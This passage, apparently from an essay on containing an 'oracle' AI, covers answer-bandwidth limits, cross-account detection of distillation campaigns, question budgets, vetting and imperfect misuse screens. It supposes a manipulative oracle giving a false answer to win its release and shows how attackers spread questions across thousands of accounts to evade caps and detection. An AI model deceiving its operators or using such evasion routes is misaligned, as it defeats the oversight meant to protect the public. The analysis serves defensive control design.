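Rounding a forecast is a simple way to reduce bandwidth. A probability given to six decimal places has about a million possible values and can carry about 20 bits. Rounded to the nearest 10%, it has 11 possible values and carries fewer than 4 bits, but is precise enough for many decisions.

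But the danger of an answer doesn't depend only on its length. A false "yes" to "Is it safe to connect this system to the internet?" takes one bit and could lead to the oracle's release. An operator who relies on short answers therefore still has to choose the questions carefully. Because people read these answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke also recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after publication. Asking which share price will rise most is a poor choice if investors will buy whichever share the oracle names.

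### What AI companies check across accounts

AI companies already have evidence that some misuse can be detected only by comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by the AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to train their own models on Claude's answers. The labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which might seem harmless on its own. The campaign became apparent when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

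The company linked the accounts using internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. It has built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. This sharing matters because a person refused by one company can ask another the next question.

This kind of monitoring is more like the Australian Bureau of Statistics' watch for suspicious usage than the audit expert, because the company can spot the signs without working out what the answers imply together. Copying a model also takes an enormous number of similar requests, which makes them conspicuous. Someone assembling a dangerous procedure might need thirty questions that look unrelated and could ask each from a different account. Success against copying is therefore weak evidence that a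 company would notice that person.

OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post of September 30, 2026 about disrupting a similar coordinated campaign. Other OpenAI documents describe checks that cover more than one message. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of attempts to talk the model out of its rules over several turns. *Our commitment to community safety* says that a limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation. OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police allow for users who never state the target, means and timing of planned violence. Investigators then have to judge incomplete evidence, as a screen must when an asker never states a purpose. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents blocking and monitoring as layers of a wider defense.

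Companies also restrict who may ask. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and also made Mythos 5, a version without Fable's strict safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists "trust-based access" as a safeguard alongside controls on the model and the surrounding system.

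Anthropic has since held back models because it judged its screen inadequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. He described the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls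 for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

### Five designs and their costs

The main options for an oracle's operator protect against different dangers, so the cheapest one depends on whom the operator distrusts.

| Design | Against one asker combining answers | Against askers who pool answers | Against a manipulative oracle | Main cost |
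|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of approved questions | Strong if staff check all the answers together | Equally strong | Limited | No new questions |
| Total question budget | Limits the number of pieces | Weak if accounts are easy to open | Limits the number of attempts | Honest users run out |
| Pooled histories | Useful if the screen recognizes the combination | Useful if it can link the askers | Little | Loss of privacy and more refusals |
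| Restricted answer formats | Slows the asker | Slows the group | Useful for carefully chosen questions | No explanations or designs |
| Vetted askers | Deters misuse | Makes pooling easier to trace | Little | Most people have no access |

A **fixed list** lets staff examine every answer before anyone else receives one. If nothing dangerous can be inferred from the complete set, the same is true of any part of it, so it doesn't matter what order the questions come in or whether askers pool their answers. With 200 approved questions, staff don't have to check the 19,900 possible pairs separately. They still have to consider what outsiders know, and the reconstruction of the 2010 census shows how much an office can miss in tables it chose itself. The greater drawback is that nobody can ask about problems the staff did not foresee, and such questions may be the main reason for having an oracle.

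For some database rules, a theorem gives a safe **question budget**, such as the 198 sums that the overlap rule could permit. No comparable theorem exists for an oracle, whose first answer might be the dangerous one. A limit on each account is also easy to avoid. The copying campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 would not have stopped the average account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, which could ask more than two million questions even with a cap of 100 each. A single budget shared by all users would close this loophole, but early users could exhaust the budget.

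Pooling users' question histories creates a new confidential database. The operator has to store it, link accounts that people may have opened separately for legitimate reasons, and protect it against the attacks that defeated earlier systems. If the screen treated the whole public as one person who had heard every answer, it would soon have to refuse ordinary questions because a stranger had asked a related one. Linking only accounts that appear to cooperate causes fewer refusals but misses groups that hide their connection.

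Restricted answer formats slow extraction by people as well as by a scheming oracle. With only yes-or-no answers, someone with no prior knowledge would need to ask thousands of questions to obtain a long procedure. An honest engineer who needed an explanation would face the same delay, but someone who lacked only one detail would hardly be slowed.

Vetting lets the operator identify, question and exclude users. Vetted users can still be manipulated, and one dishonest user can pass answers to outsiders. The operator must also decide whose work deserves access. A researcher at a large hospital may find it much easier to prove good intentions than an independent scientist with the same question.

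### Why an imperfect screen may be worth having

The results on databases and language models mostly concern guarantees, but an operator may have good reason to use a screen that doesn't provide one. Suppose each question in a harmful project has an independent 2% chance of prompting an investigation. An asker who needs 30 questions has a 45% chance of being investigated, and one who needs 100 has an 87% chance. Forcing an attacker to ask more questions can therefore be useful even if the attack would eventually succeed.

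Delaying a user is also more useful with an oracle than with a database. A patient's confidentiality is breached as soon as a user deduces the diagnosis, but someone who deduces how to make a poison still needs materials, equipment and practice, and the authorities may intervene in the meantime. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

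The calculation is too optimistic if an attacker can learn which questions trigger an investigation, or can use accounts that can't be traced. Anthropic found that when it banned one account, another took its place, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If an attacker has automated its questions and has thousands of accounts, raising the number of questions it needs may not make the attack much harder.

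A small group of vetted askers removes much of that advantage. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs who might be cooperating, compared with about 500 billion pairs among a million accounts. The operator can also find out what the 50 already know, ask why they need an answer, and keep a record of each person's questions that they cannot escape by opening another account. Adam and Wortmann thought auditing might be practical for small, dedicated systems, and an oracle with vetted askers and a narrow subject is closer to that than a public chatbot is. The operator would still need some other protection against an oracle that chose its answers to influence those 50 people.
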